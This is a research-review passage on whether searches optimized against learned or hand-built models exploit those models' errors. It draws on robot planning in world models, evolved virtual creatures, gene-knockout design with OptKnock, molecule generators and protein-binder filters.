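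The stronger claim, that filtering hardly reduces the overstatement, requires much stronger assumptions. It holds if most of the variance that affects reward is invisible and unrelated to the violations, or if the invisible errors have the heavier tail. A large search makes it more likely to hold, up to a point. It fails if visible errors raise predicted reward the most or have the heavier tail, or if both kinds of error come from the same unfamiliar plans. A short list of reachable plans makes it less likely to hold, as does a wide spread of true values, although the filter may then improve the forecast far more than it improves the plan.

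A count of ten thousand plans also overstates the size of a search if many of them are near-copies. If the simulator makes nearly the same error on a thousand schedules that differ by one day of school closure, those schedules count as little more than one draw. The count can instead understate the search when an optimizer improves its plans step by step, because it can then reach errors that random sampling would need billions of draws to find. The number of simulator runs is therefore a poor measure of how far a search has gone into the tail.

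## What happens when planners in learned world models are checked?

Robot planning tests the claim fairly directly, because researchers can carry out a plan and compare the outcome with the prediction. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, November 2026) does this after every round of a search, so it shows when a plan keeps improving in the simulator but stops improving in reality.

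Tian, Wen and Li studied world models that other groups had released. Their main tasks were Wall and TwoRoom, where an agent must go through a door into another room, and Cube, where a robot arm must move a cube. Each model has an encoder, which turns a camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a predictor, which estimates the next latent state after a block of five actions. The planner receives an image of the goal and searches for five blocks of actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal's latent state. That distance is the predicted cost, so a low predicted cost corresponds to a high predicted reward. An ordinary computer simulation of the task stands in for reality, so the researchers could measure the true cost of any plan.

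The search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, scores each in the model, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and fits a new normal distribution to them. After 30 iterations, or 9,000 predictions, it returns the mean of the last distribution as its plan. Each iteration therefore concentrates the search around the sequences that scored well in the model.

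On the 148 Wall problems, the plan's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. With 60 iterations, it ended at 0.28. After iteration 11, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost rose, so the model increasingly overstated how good the plan was. The success rate fell only slightly on Cube (from 0.68 to 0.64) and TwoRoom (from 0.80 to 0.77), even though the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

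The study summarizes this as an adversarial rate, the share of problems solved at some iteration that the final plan fails. On Wall, some iteration solved 122 problems and the final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52 percent. The rate was 16 percent on Cube and 7 percent on TwoRoom. This rate can't be negative, and it counts chance failures as well as exploitation, since a plan that ends near the edge of the goal region will succeed at some iterations and fail at others. A more cautious measure is the net loss, which is how many fewer problems the final plans solve than the plans from the best single iteration. CEM solved about 83 Wall problems at its best iteration, and the net loss was about 25. On Cube the net loss was about 8 problems out of 200.

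Another measurement makes luck an unlikely explanation for Wall. Tian, Wen and Li executed 50 candidates from the same iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44 percent did, so by then CEM was choosing mostly on model error. This percentage corresponds to the factor of 4/6 in the Bayesian adjustment described earlier. It probably fell because the surviving candidates had become so similar that few real differences remained.

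The effect varies widely between tasks. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven had adversarial rates between 14 and 68 percent, and the other six had rates of at most 8 percent. With DINO-WM, the model behind the Wall results, CEM lost none of the 46 problems it solved on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and none of 50 in a maze.

### Limiting the actions and inspecting the predictions

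The simplest safeguard is to clip every action to the range found in the training data. Unlike a structural constraint, which tests the predictions, clipping restricts the plans. On Wall, it lowers the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 percent and raises success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, the rate stays at 16 percent. Only 3 percent of the actions were out of range before clipping, and the search had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, the rate drops from 7 to 1 percent, but success also drops, from 0.77 to 0.70, so a lower adversarial rate doesn't guarantee a better planner. *Back on Track* (2026) likewise reports that having a robot planner sample actions that resemble its recorded data reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it.

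Inspecting the prediction itself works even less well. Tian, Wen and Li tested how well various scores could tell failing plans from working ones. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen working one, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Distance from the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. In all but one case on Wall and in 95 percent of cases on Cube, the predicted end of a failing plan lay as close to the training data as a real image does. No test of whether the predicted scene is possible could reject it, because the agent can stand at the goal, even though the plan doesn't lead there.

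*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks. Distance to the goal separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from the image the robot reached, and 0.54 when computed from the predicted image.

### Reading the actions back

The check that helped most compares the prediction with the plan. Tian, Wen and Li trained a small network on recorded data to estimate, from two consecutive latent states, the sum of the five actions between them. During the search, the network makes this estimate from the predicted states of every candidate plan, and the planner adds the weighted squared difference between the estimated and planned sums to the predicted cost. They call this a round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back. A large mismatch penalizes a plan but doesn't exclude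 it, so the plan can still be chosen if its predicted cost is low enough.

The table gives the share of problems that the final plan solved.

| Search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| with clipped actions | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CEM, 60 iterations | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| with the round-trip check | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
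| CEM, 30 iterations, three times the samples | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| with the round-trip check | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

On Wall, the check cuts the adversarial rate from 52 to 10 percent. Its success there depended a lot on the particular error CEM was exploiting. Tian, Wen and Li traced that error to faulty position labels in the training data, where an action that shifts the agent by two units in the images changes its stored position by only one. The model learned both rates and its validation loss looked normal, but it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent's position. CEM exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

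Suppose a planned block of actions sums to 10, but the predicted states show a movement that follows a sum of 5 in the recorded data. Because that movement is ordinary, the small network can accurately infer the sum from it. The network outputs 5, and the plan receives a penalty for the difference. A check of the predicted scene alone would miss this error, but one that also uses data on which actions usually produce which movements can catch it.

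One might expect an optimizer to find a way around a check that is part of its own objective. On Wall, it would have had to find oversized actions that the small network also misread, by the right amount and in the right direction. The actions that lowered the predicted cost were the same ones that caused the mismatch, which is the favourable case of correlated errors. The penalty doesn't need to identify bad plans, either. If r is a plan's mismatch, ĉ its predicted cost and λ the weight of the penalty, the planner chooses the best working plan over the best overrated one whenever

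λ (r_overrated − r_working) > ĉ_working − ĉ_overrated.

In words, the extra mismatch only has to outweigh the advantage that the model wrongly gives the overrated plan.

Correcting the data worked slightly better than the check. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, CEM without the check solved 82 percent of the Wall problems, with an adversarial rate of 5 percent. Penalizing disagreement among five versions of the model raised success to only 61 percent, probably because networks trained on the same wrong labels make the same errors.

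### What the round-trip check misses

The check can also miss some errors. The small network estimates only the sum of each block of five actions, because many different sequences connect the same two states. When the researchers trained it to estimate the individual actions on TwoRoom, it did no better than predicting their average. The sums can still agree when the model is wrong about what happens if the same five actions come in a different order.

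Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, may be a case of exploitation that the check mostly misses. CEM lost 47 percent of the problems it had solved there, nearly as many as on Wall, but the check raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41. Tian, Wen and Li note that joint torques act through richer dynamics than the movements on Wall, so a sum of actions is a poorer guide to what the arm will do. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) found another weakness in a related check on robot models that predict both actions and their outcomes. Agreement between the two was strongly associated with success, but some failed trajectories with little motion also looked consistent, because a prediction in which little moves contains little that could be contradicted.

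More search can also weaken the check. On Wall, doubling the number of iterations lowers success with the check from 0.76 to 0.65, a loss of about 16 problems, although this is still more than twice the 0.28 that CEM reaches alone. On Cube, success rises slightly, from 0.79 to 0.82. Tripling the samples per iteration causes no such drop on Wall, so the loss there seems to come from repeated refinement rather than from comparing more plans.

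The remaining failures matter most for the concentration claim, but the researchers do not sort them by whether the check can detect the error. After 30 iterations with the check, the final plan fails on about 35 Wall problems, and the adversarial rate implies that an earlier plan had solved roughly a dozen of these. If the final plans for those dozen problems have mismatches as small as those of working plans, the search has moved to errors that the check cannot detect. If their mismatches are large, the penalty was too weak. The same two explanations could also account for the plans lost between iterations 30 and 60. The researchers already compute the mismatch for every candidate, so the comparison would need no new experiments on the robot tasks.

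The check can also reduce success when there is little to correct. With another model, JEPA-WM, CEM had an adversarial rate of only 6 percent on PushT, and adding the check lowered its success from 0.67 to 0.52.

### Planners that exploit their models less

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, by Samuel Younger, tested planners that steer a simulated robot around hazards. For each executed plan, Younger compared the predicted return, the total of future rewards, with the return the robot received. At the shortest planning horizon, the predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for all planners, whether they sampled plans or improved them with gradients. Much of this overestimate is unsurprising, because the model learned to estimate what the better actions in its data would earn, not the average ones. That kind of bias affects all plans, whether or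 not a planner searched for them. The study compared planners only with one another, so it doesn't show how much smaller the overestimate would be for unoptimized plans. Giving the sampling planners 128 times as many sequences did not sharply reduce their returns. On the easier task, the average return of one rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while that of another, CEM, fell from 0.98 to 0.94. The robot has only two controls, so the space of plans to search is small.

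A short search that starts from sensible plans may not go far enough to exploit many of the model's errors. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) start from five plans proposed by a trained policy and improve each with a single gradient step. This takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the standard planner. Their objective penalizes plans on which several value estimates disagree, a common defence against exploitation. Removing this penalty barely changed the scores on three of four tasks and raised success from 0.67 to 1.00 on the fourth. The evidence is indirect and rests on three random seeds per task. The penalty also mattered more when they used the planner during training too.

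For each failure, Jia and colleagues checked whether the model would have chosen a known solution if the search had tried it. In 17 of 20 PushT failures, the model gave the known solution a lower predicted cost than any of the 900 candidates they recorded, so the search had missed a good plan that the model would have ranked first. On Metaworld, the known solution never scored better than CEM's candidates. Averaging recorded demonstrations without using the model solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, whereas using the model to choose among them solved at most 87.

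On Wall, Jia and colleagues classed 19 of 25 failures as failures of search. This can be consistent with the 52 percent adversarial rate that Tian, Wen and Li found, because a plan can be badly overrated and still score worse than a solution that the search never tried. Tian, Wen and Li would count such a plan as adversarial, while Jia and colleagues would count it as a search failure. The choice of trained model also matters, since Tian, Wen and Li found an adversarial rate of only 14 percent for CEM on Wall when they used JEPA-WM.

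Some model error has almost no effect on planning. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) executed 128 candidate plans from each starting situation. Depending on the model and task, 35 to 83 percent of the variance in the cost error was common to all candidates in a situation, so that part of the error couldn't change which plan looked best. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 of their configurations but significantly improved the choice of plan in only seven. Adding candidates kept helping when they selected plans by true outcome, but the gains levelled off when they selected by prediction, which is a milder problem than the decline on Wall.

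*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), however, included an unoptimized baseline and found heavy exploitation. It examined a planner that uses gradients to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Over 90 gradient steps, the gap between the robot's true and predicted distance from the goal grew from 8.6 to 16.7. The true distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then stalled and ended at 23.4. Among plans from this search, the model's ranking was uncorrelated with the true ranking (−0.03), and the average overstatement was 17.4. Among action sequences copied from the training data, the correlation was 0.41 and the average overstatement was 1.9. The model could therefore be used to compare ordinary plans, but not plans that a long search had tuned to it.

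In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) reports a small result in the same direction. Successes in 16 trials fell from 9 to 8 to 7 as the number of updates allowed at one planning step rose from 4 to 8 to 12. All the changes occurred in one of eight scenes, so this is little more than an anecdote.

Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan. When the agent on Wall could observe where its first plan had taken it and then plan again, CEM solved 88 percent of the problems without the round-trip check and 89 percent with it. These searches also stopped after 10 iterations, before the plans had begun to get worse. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, retrained DINO-WM on the true outcomes of plans from a gradient-based planner. After retraining, CEM's success in a maze task fell from 90 to 62 percent when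 it had to commit to one plan, but rose from 90 to 96 percent when it could replan. A benchmark that allows replanning can therefore hide how often a single search goes wrong.

### Walls, free energy and friction

The round-trip check relies on a trained network, whereas a structural constraint does not have to be learned from data. In the maze experiment, one such constraint is that the robot cannot be inside a wall. The planner sets subgoals, which are predicted states that the robot should reach next, and Liu and colleagues decoded these into maze coordinates. On tasks that the planner solved in some runs and failed in others, 2.34 percent of subgoals in failed runs lay inside a wall, compared with 0.89 percent in successful runs. A filter that rejected positions inside walls would have passed nearly 98 percent of the subgoals in failed runs.

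That figure may understate the filter's value, because a single bad subgoal can ruin a run. If a run had 35 subgoals and each had an independent 2.34 percent chance of lying inside a wall, 56 percent of failed runs would contain at least one such subgoal. But impossible subgoals probably come in clusters, which would lower that share. Nobody has rerun this search with the filter on to see which errors the search then finds.

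Some of the clearest examples of visible error come from evolutionary searches in hand-written physics simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who bred virtual creatures by selection. In one case the creatures had to swim, and the simulator used a simple method to calculate motion that was accurate for normal movements but accumulated errors for very fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and let them swim at unrealistic speeds. Other creatures, bred to jump, knocked two body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air.

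Comparing each swimmer's energy with the work its muscles had done would have caught the first trick, but the search had no such check. This fits the model with two kinds of error, in which the winner of an unfiltered search usually exploits visible error too. These stories are a biased sample, though, because researchers noticed the creatures by their absurd movements. A creature that benefited from slightly wrong water resistance would have passed for a good swimmer.

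A measure called iKCE (imagined kinematic-consistency error) has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same when the physics changes. It compares each predicted state with the state the walker would reach if it kept moving at constant velocity, and averages the squared differences. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) applied it to DreamerV3, a world model that had learned to simulate a two-legged walker, and varied the friction of the ground. As friction fell from 0.5 to 0.1 of its normal value, the trained walking policy's reward in the real simulation dropped from about 650 to about 200. In the model's predictions, iKCE stayed statistically flat across the range of friction, with the largest average only 1.32 times the smallest. In the real simulation, it rose as the ground became more slippery.

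This experiment didn't test whether an optimizer can defeat a physical check, though its result is sometimes taken as a case of that. The reward collapsed because the researchers changed the friction, and no search chose plans for their low iKCE. The model also saw only five observations, covering an eighth of a second and less than one stride, before it had to predict the rest. That may have been too little evidence to tell that the ground was slippery, although a version trained on the full range of friction was just as insensitive.

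iKCE would make a poor filter in any case, since no fixed value marks a correct prediction. Real walking doesn't proceed at constant velocity, so a score of zero would itself be wrong. Over 16 steps, the model's score at normal friction was about 180 times that of real motion. A filter set to the level of real motion would reject the model's ordinary predictions, and one loose enough to accept them would not react to friction.

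One control experiment comes closer to testing an optimizer. Schäfer and colleagues trained a second policy on imagined sequences of 64 steps instead of 15. It earned about 400 in reality, compared with 955 for the original, while iKCE remained as flat across friction levels. The longer sequences could have let the policy exploit errors that iKCE doesn't capture, such as the timing of footfalls or a gradual drift in position. Schäfer and colleagues don't claim this happened, because training over such long sequences is often unstable for other reasons.

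## What do designs optimized inside biological models show?

Engineers use models of cell metabolism to decide which genes to delete from a bacterium so that it makes more of a useful chemical. People build these models by hand from known reactions. The models' predictions satisfy mass balance exactly, so a search inside them can't exploit any error that a mass-balance check would reveal. Searches for drug molecules and new proteins usually rely on learned models instead, and laboratories have tested thousands of the designed proteins.

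### Flux balance analysis and OptKnock

Flux balance analysis (FBA) predicts how fast each reaction in a cell runs. The rates, called fluxes, form a list v, and a table S records how much of each substance each reaction makes or uses. If the amount of each substance in the cell stays constant, the reactions make it as fast as they use it, so Sv = 0. Each flux also has a lower and an upper bound, which reflect the nutrient supply and which reactions run in only one direction.

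Many flux patterns satisfy these conditions. Apaydin, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust mutant strain design by pessimistic optimization*, used iAF1260, a model of the bacterium *E. coli* with 1,658 substances and 2,936 reactions. Its fluxes can therefore vary in at least 1,278 independent directions without upsetting the balance, although the bounds block some of them. To choose among the patterns, FBA usually assumes that the cell grows as fast as it can. That is reasonable for natural strains, which evolved under pressure to grow, but less so for a newly engineered mutant. Even at the maximum growth rate, several flux patterns may be possible.

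OptKnock was the first systematic method for choosing gene deletions by optimization, according to the review *Co-evolution of strain design methods* (Machado and Herrgård, 2015). For each set of deletions up to a chosen size, it calculates the fastest growth that the remaining reactions allow. It then selects the set with the highest flux of the desired product at its fastest growth rate. When several flux patterns tie for fastest growth, OptKnock assumes that the cell uses the one that makes the most product.

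A cell with three reactions shows how this can go wrong. Reaction 1 turns a nutrient into new cell mass and releases one unit of a by-product, B, per unit of growth. Reaction 2 turns B into the product the engineers want and exports it. Reaction 3 exports B as waste. The nutrient supply limits reaction 1 to 10 units an hour, and the balance equation for B is v₁ − v₂ − v₃ = 0.

| Flux pattern | Growth (v₁) | Product (v₂) | Waste (v₃) | v₁ − v₂ − v₃ |
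|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one OptKnock assumes | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| An alternative with equal growth | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Mass balances in both rows, but the cell makes no product in the second. If the cell follows the second row, the prediction is wrong by (0, 10, −10). A mass-balance check cannot detect this error because S, which corresponds here to the Jacobian J, maps it to zero. Deleting reaction 3 would force the cell to make 10 units of product. OptKnock predicts 10 units with or without that deletion, so it does not favor making it.

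Mass balance still prevents far larger errors. In a small teaching network in *RobOKoD* (Stanford, Millard and Swainston, 2015), 10 units of nutrient enter the cell and every flux has an upper bound of 1,000. A search that ignored mass balance could predict 1,000 units of product from those 10 units, while one that enforces it predicts 10. Structural checks therefore substantially reduce overstatement in these models, even though the remaining 10 units may be entirely overstatement.

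Full-size models have the same ambiguity. In the software tutorial *predict gene knockout strategies*, OptKnock finds a single deletion in a genome-scale *E. coli* model that should yield an acetate flux of 13.94. The results also show that the mutant's acetate flux could be anywhere from 0 to 14.19.

Tepper and Shlomi's *RobustKnock* accounts for competing pathways. It picks the deletions that maximize the lowest product output among the flux patterns with the fastest growth. In the three-reaction cell, it would delete reaction 3. Hassani, Moosavi and colleagues (2024) write in *FastKnock* that few people have used RobustKnock because it is difficult to implement. Machado and Herrgård mention a simpler remedy, which is to tilt the growth objective slightly so that it favors the flux pattern with less product when growth is tied.

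Breaking ties doesn't help if the cell grows a little more slowly than it could. Suppose each unit of waste the three-reaction cell exports reduces its growth by 0.01 units. Growth is then 10 if all of B becomes product and 9.9 if it all becomes waste. This breaks the tie, so both OptKnock and RobustKnock predict 10 units of product without any deletion. But a cell that grows 1 percent below its maximum may make no product.

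### Worst cases in two models of *E. coli*

P-OptKnock, the pessimistic method that Apaydin and colleagues developed, lets the cell grow at any rate down to (1 − ε) times its maximum. For each set of deletions, it assumes the flux pattern that makes the least product, and it chooses the set for which this minimum is highest. With ε = 0, it is similar to RobustKnock. Apaydin and colleagues also tested ROOM, which assumes that a mutant changes its fluxes as little as possible from those of the original strain, and which also has a pessimistic version.

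They first used a core model of *E. coli* with 75 reactions and looked for deletions that raise the output of succinate, an industrial chemical. The cell takes up 100 millimoles of glucose per gram of dry cell mass per hour, and the table gives succinate fluxes in the same units.

| Deletions allowed | OptKnock's prediction | ROOM's prediction | Guaranteed by the pessimistic design at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
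| 3 | 110.18 | 93.92 | 76.97 |
| 4 | 123.31 | 108.22 | 82.36 |
| 5 | 129.79 | 115.58 | 107.07 |

To test OptKnock's three-deletion design, Apaydin and colleagues kept its deletions and recalculated the worst case while raising ε from 0 to 0.4. The succinate flux fell quickly to zero, as it did for OptKnock's four-deletion design. The pessimistic three-deletion design still yields at least 76.97 at ε = 0.4. At that ε, both pessimistic methods give the same deletions. This guaranteed minimum is 30 percent below what OptKnock predicted for its own design.

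With five deletions, ROOM and the pessimistic methods choose the same design. ROOM predicts 115.58 for it, and the worst case is only 7 percent lower. Apaydin and colleagues suggest that additional deletions restrict what a surviving mutant can do. Raising the limit gives the search more designs to choose from, but it doesn't always lead to more exploitation, because it also leaves the cell with fewer flux patterns that could undermine the prediction.

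The larger iAF1260 model gives a different result for OptKnock. With three deletions and no oxygen, OptKnock and P-OptKnock choose the same design. At maximum growth, its succinate flux is fixed at 8.23. At ε = 1, where the cell need only reach a set minimum growth rate, the flux can range from 4.78 to 80.52. The worst case is 42 percent below the predicted 8.23, but it still exceeds the 0.37 that the original strain can make at full growth. ROOM's design has a predicted flux of 31.36 and a worst case of zero. An optimistic search can therefore end on a robust design, so it does not always exploit what mass balance fails to rule out.

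Apaydin and colleagues calculated these worst cases but built no strains. A real cell needn't follow either the worst flux pattern or the best one, so the design predicted to yield 110.18 might yield nearly that much or almost nothing. The calculation is possible because people wrote the model by hand, including its assumption about growth, and can relax that assumption by a known amount. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a similar safeguard, a world model that covers a range of possibilities. When a neural network has learned a wrong assumption from its data, there is no such list of alternatives to check.

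### Laboratory results for gene deletions

Some of these designs have worked. Machado and Herrgård describe three OptKnock designs for lactate that researchers built in *E. coli* and then let evolve under selection for faster growth. All three strains evolved towards the predicted increase in lactate. Selection for growth makes OptKnock's central assumption more accurate, because it favours cells that grow as fast as their remaining reactions allow. But it can't favour one flux pattern over another when both allow equal growth.

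Another method removes reactions until only the most efficient pathways remain. One of its *E. coli* strains produced 0.49 grams of ethanol per gram of feedstock, compared with a prediction of 0.36 to 0.51, and another produced 0.45, compared with a prediction of 0.50. These strains needed eight or nine deletions, which fits the finding that further deletions can make a design more predictable. The method's predictions were less accurate for two other products, isobutanol and diapolycopendial.

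These examples can't give a success rate, because the review collects successful applications and doesn't count failures. The original publications reported laboratory tests for only four of the methods that Machado and Herrgård reviewed. Stanford and colleagues say that designs from existing methods do not translate well into successful strains, but they give no rate. The laboratory record therefore can't show how often strains fail because OptKnock's predictions are optimistic.

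### Molecule generators and their scoring models

In drug design, a generator proposes molecules and a learned model predicts whether each will act on a particular protein. Software also checks each molecule against a structural constraint called validity, which requires the molecule's written formula to give every atom a permitted number of bonds.

A valid molecule can still be useless. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested a trivial generator that inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of their paper, the generator's output scored 1.000 out of 1 on both validity and novelty, and beat most of the serious generators on a standard measure of resemblance to real molecules.

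Their main experiment tested whether generators exploit the model that scores them. For each of three proteins, Renz and colleagues split a set of known active and inactive molecules into two halves and trained three scoring models:

- The guiding model learned from the first half, and the generator tried to maximize its score.
- A control model learned from the same half with a different random seed.
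- Another control model learned from the second half.

All three models were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and the score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. A truly active molecule should tend to score well on all three. Over ten runs with each of three generators, the guiding score kept rising while the control scores lagged far behind, and the score from the second half of the data sometimes fell.

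Many high-scoring molecules contained reactive groups, nitrogen–fluorine bonds or long chains that chemists could not realistically make. These molecules passed the validity check and raised the generator's score, but a medicinal chemist would have rejected them. The experiment was entirely computational, so it doesn't show how many would have acted on the protein.

In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) argued that the generators did not cause the gap in scores. They set aside a tenth of the data before training, then scored those molecules and close variants of them with all three models. The models already disagreed on these molecules. For one of the proteins, EGFR, the molecules with the highest guiding scores (0.5 to 0.6) scored below 0.2 on the model trained on the other half. They then used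 this disagreement to calculate the control scores to expect at each stage of a generator's run. The actual control scores did not fall below the expected range.

They blamed the data, only 667 to 842 molecules per protein, of which 40 to 140 were active. Many models fit such a small set about equally well but rank different molecules highest. To test this explanation, Langevin and colleagues set up two tasks on which the models' scores agreed from the start. In one, they split pairs of similar molecules between the two halves of a new data set. In the other, they kept one of the original data sets and changed the random forests so that they depended less on individual molecules. The same generators then produced molecules with similar guiding and control scores.

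But Langevin and colleagues also started the generators from molecules in the test set, whereas Renz and colleagues had started them from a random sample of a much larger database. Starting close to the training data may have kept the search in a region where the models agreed. Langevin and colleagues consider such a starting point a condition for good results, so their experiment doesn't show that agreement on ordinary molecules is enough when a search starts or moves further from that data.

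The dispute bears more on what causes the overstatement than on whether it occurs. If the highest-scoring ordinary molecules already score far lower on a control model, picking them produces an optimizer's curse even if the generator exploits nothing. Langevin and colleagues show that this could account for the whole gap, but they explicitly leave open the possibility that generators also exploit the models.

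Langevin and colleagues' results also show that agreement between models is a weak test. Even when the control scores stayed close to the guiding score, one generator produced strings of repeated rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. They conclude that poor chemistry and the gap in scores are largely separate problems. All the scoring models had learned from the same kind of data, so comparing them can't reveal an error they share. The robot planner on Wall had a similar problem when five models learned from the same faulty labels. Kajino (2023) notes that studies often judge new molecules with a learned predictor when laboratory measurements would be costly, which leaves such shared errors undetected.

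Generators can also exploit scores from physical simulations of how a molecule fits its target. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* explains that a generator can add long, flexible carbon chains to increase contact with the protein. The molecule scores better and stays valid, but becomes harder to make and less able to cross cell membranes. According to the review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, the risk of exploitation is greater when a generator optimizes such a score than when researchers use it only to rank finished molecules.

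### Filters for protein binders

Protein designers have laboratory data on filters of this kind. A binder is a protein that attaches to a target protein, for example to block a virus. Designers typically generate a three-dimensional shape that fits the target, then look for a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 uses the sequence to predict the binder's shape and how it sits on the target. Designers keep the design if the prediction has high confidence and matches the intended shape.

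This resembles the round-trip check in robot planning because it goes from shape to sequence and back. The predictor is a learned model that can reject good designs and accept bad ones, so the check is not a structural constraint.

The filter helped a great deal when applied to designs from a different program. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett and colleagues (2023) generated about two million designs for each target with Rosetta, a program based on physical energies. For each target, they tested about 15,000 designs selected by physical filters and about 5,000 that AlphaFold2 had helped to select. Baker Lab's *Deep learning improves protein binder design tenfold* (2023) reports that such filters increased the overall success rate by a factor of ten. Rosetta had not optimized these designs against AlphaFold2, so the search could not exploit AlphaFold2's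 errors.

A larger comparison, *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* (Overath et al., 2025), computed more than 200 features for each of 3,766 designs that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. The best single features measured confidence in the contact between the two proteins. One of these, ipSAE from AlphaFold3, had an average precision 1.4 times that of a commonly used alternative. (Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the true binders at the top. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to the share of binders for a random one.) Adding physical measures, such as how closely the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions further, so the confidence scores had missed some errors that those measures could detect.

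Predictors also differ in which binders they identify. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied several predictors to an older set of designs that no one had filtered with AlphaFold, and kept the top 1 percent as ranked by each. The resulting selections contained largely different sets of true binders. Requiring designs to pass several predictors sharply reduced the share of true binders that were kept. Using several predictors can therefore guard against the errors of one, but it also discards many designs that would have worked.

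One filter may catch an error that another misses. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes an antibody fragment designed to bind the virus that causes COVID-19. It had the intended fold and attached to the intended site, but in the wrong orientation. The researchers had filtered designs with a modified version of the structure predictor RoseTTAFold2, which had limited power to reject bad ones. AlphaFold3, released after the design work, predicted the actual orientation and would have led the researchers to reject the design.

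Other failures follow a pattern in the sequence. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, a study of designed receptors for immune cells, found that one design method used unusually large amounts of alanine, a small amino acid. The researchers think this leaves the contact surface poorly packed, so the designs bind weakly despite passing the recommended computational checks. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* likewise reports that sequence features learned from natural proteins are associated with a design's success in ways that structural scores miss.

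### Predictors inside the search

Optimizing a design directly against a learned predictor can produce proteins that work, although it should also increase the risk of exploiting the predictor's errors. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) describes a method that designs proteins using AlphaFold2's internal weights, and reports that 10 to 100 percent of its designs succeeded in the laboratory, depending on the target.

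*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports a more detailed test. In its campaigns, AI models chose and ran the design tools, ranked candidates with a score based on three structure predictors, and put most of the designs they submitted through further rounds of optimization. Two laboratories then tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets, and 354 (27 percent) bound.

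Most of the designs that passed the checks therefore failed. The failure rate alone doesn't measure how much the confidence scores overstate success, because a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of such designs will bind. It would be a better sign of exploitation if the predictors used in the search had become worse at telling the selected designs apart.

There is some evidence that optimizers find simulator errors. After the campaigns, Shanehsazzadeh scored the designs again with ten predictors. The three that the campaigns had used for ranking reached an average precision of 0.52, while the other seven reached 0.57. A random ranking would have scored 0.31. The same three predictors had reached 0.66 on 3,532 designs from Overath and colleagues' collection, where a random ranking would have scored about 0.11 because only 11 percent of the designs bound. Their advantage over chance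 was therefore much smaller on designs they had helped to select.

The comparison is consistent with mild exploitation but doesn't establish it, because other causes could produce the same result. Shanehsazzadeh points out that filtering leaves only designs with similar scores, which are harder to rank even if none of the scores is inflated. The other group also contained seven predictors instead of three, and averaging more predictors could improve the ranking by itself.

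Higher-ranked designs bound their targets more often, which is evidence against severe exploitation. The AI models ranked their 30 designs for each target mainly by score. Across 41 lists, 49 percent of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 44 percent of the top five, 39 percent of the top ten and 28 percent of all 30. On Wall, by contrast, further optimization made the plans worse.

More computing didn't seem to hurt either. When one of the AI models worked on a single target at a time, with 2.8 times as much computing per target, 143 of 390 designs bound, compared with 104 of 390 when it worked on all the targets at once. Focusing on one target may have helped as much as the additional computing, so this is weak evidence about the effect of stronger search.

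The clearest failure was MBP, a bacterial protein that none of 90 designs bound. Control proteins known to bind MBP did so in the same test, so a faulty target can't explain the result. The predictors gave the MBP designs a median confidence score of about 0.7, barely below the 0.72 for designs against VEGF-A, a human growth factor that 54 of 90 designs bound.

Optimization could have caused this similarity. A search that refines designs until they score well may reach similar scores on an easy target and a hard one, even though far fewer of the designs for the hard target work. Comparing the MBP and VEGF-A candidates' scores before refinement would help test this explanation. If the MBP candidates started with much lower scores and then caught up, refinement would have removed a warning sign that was present in the initial scores.

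## What do models of people and economies show?

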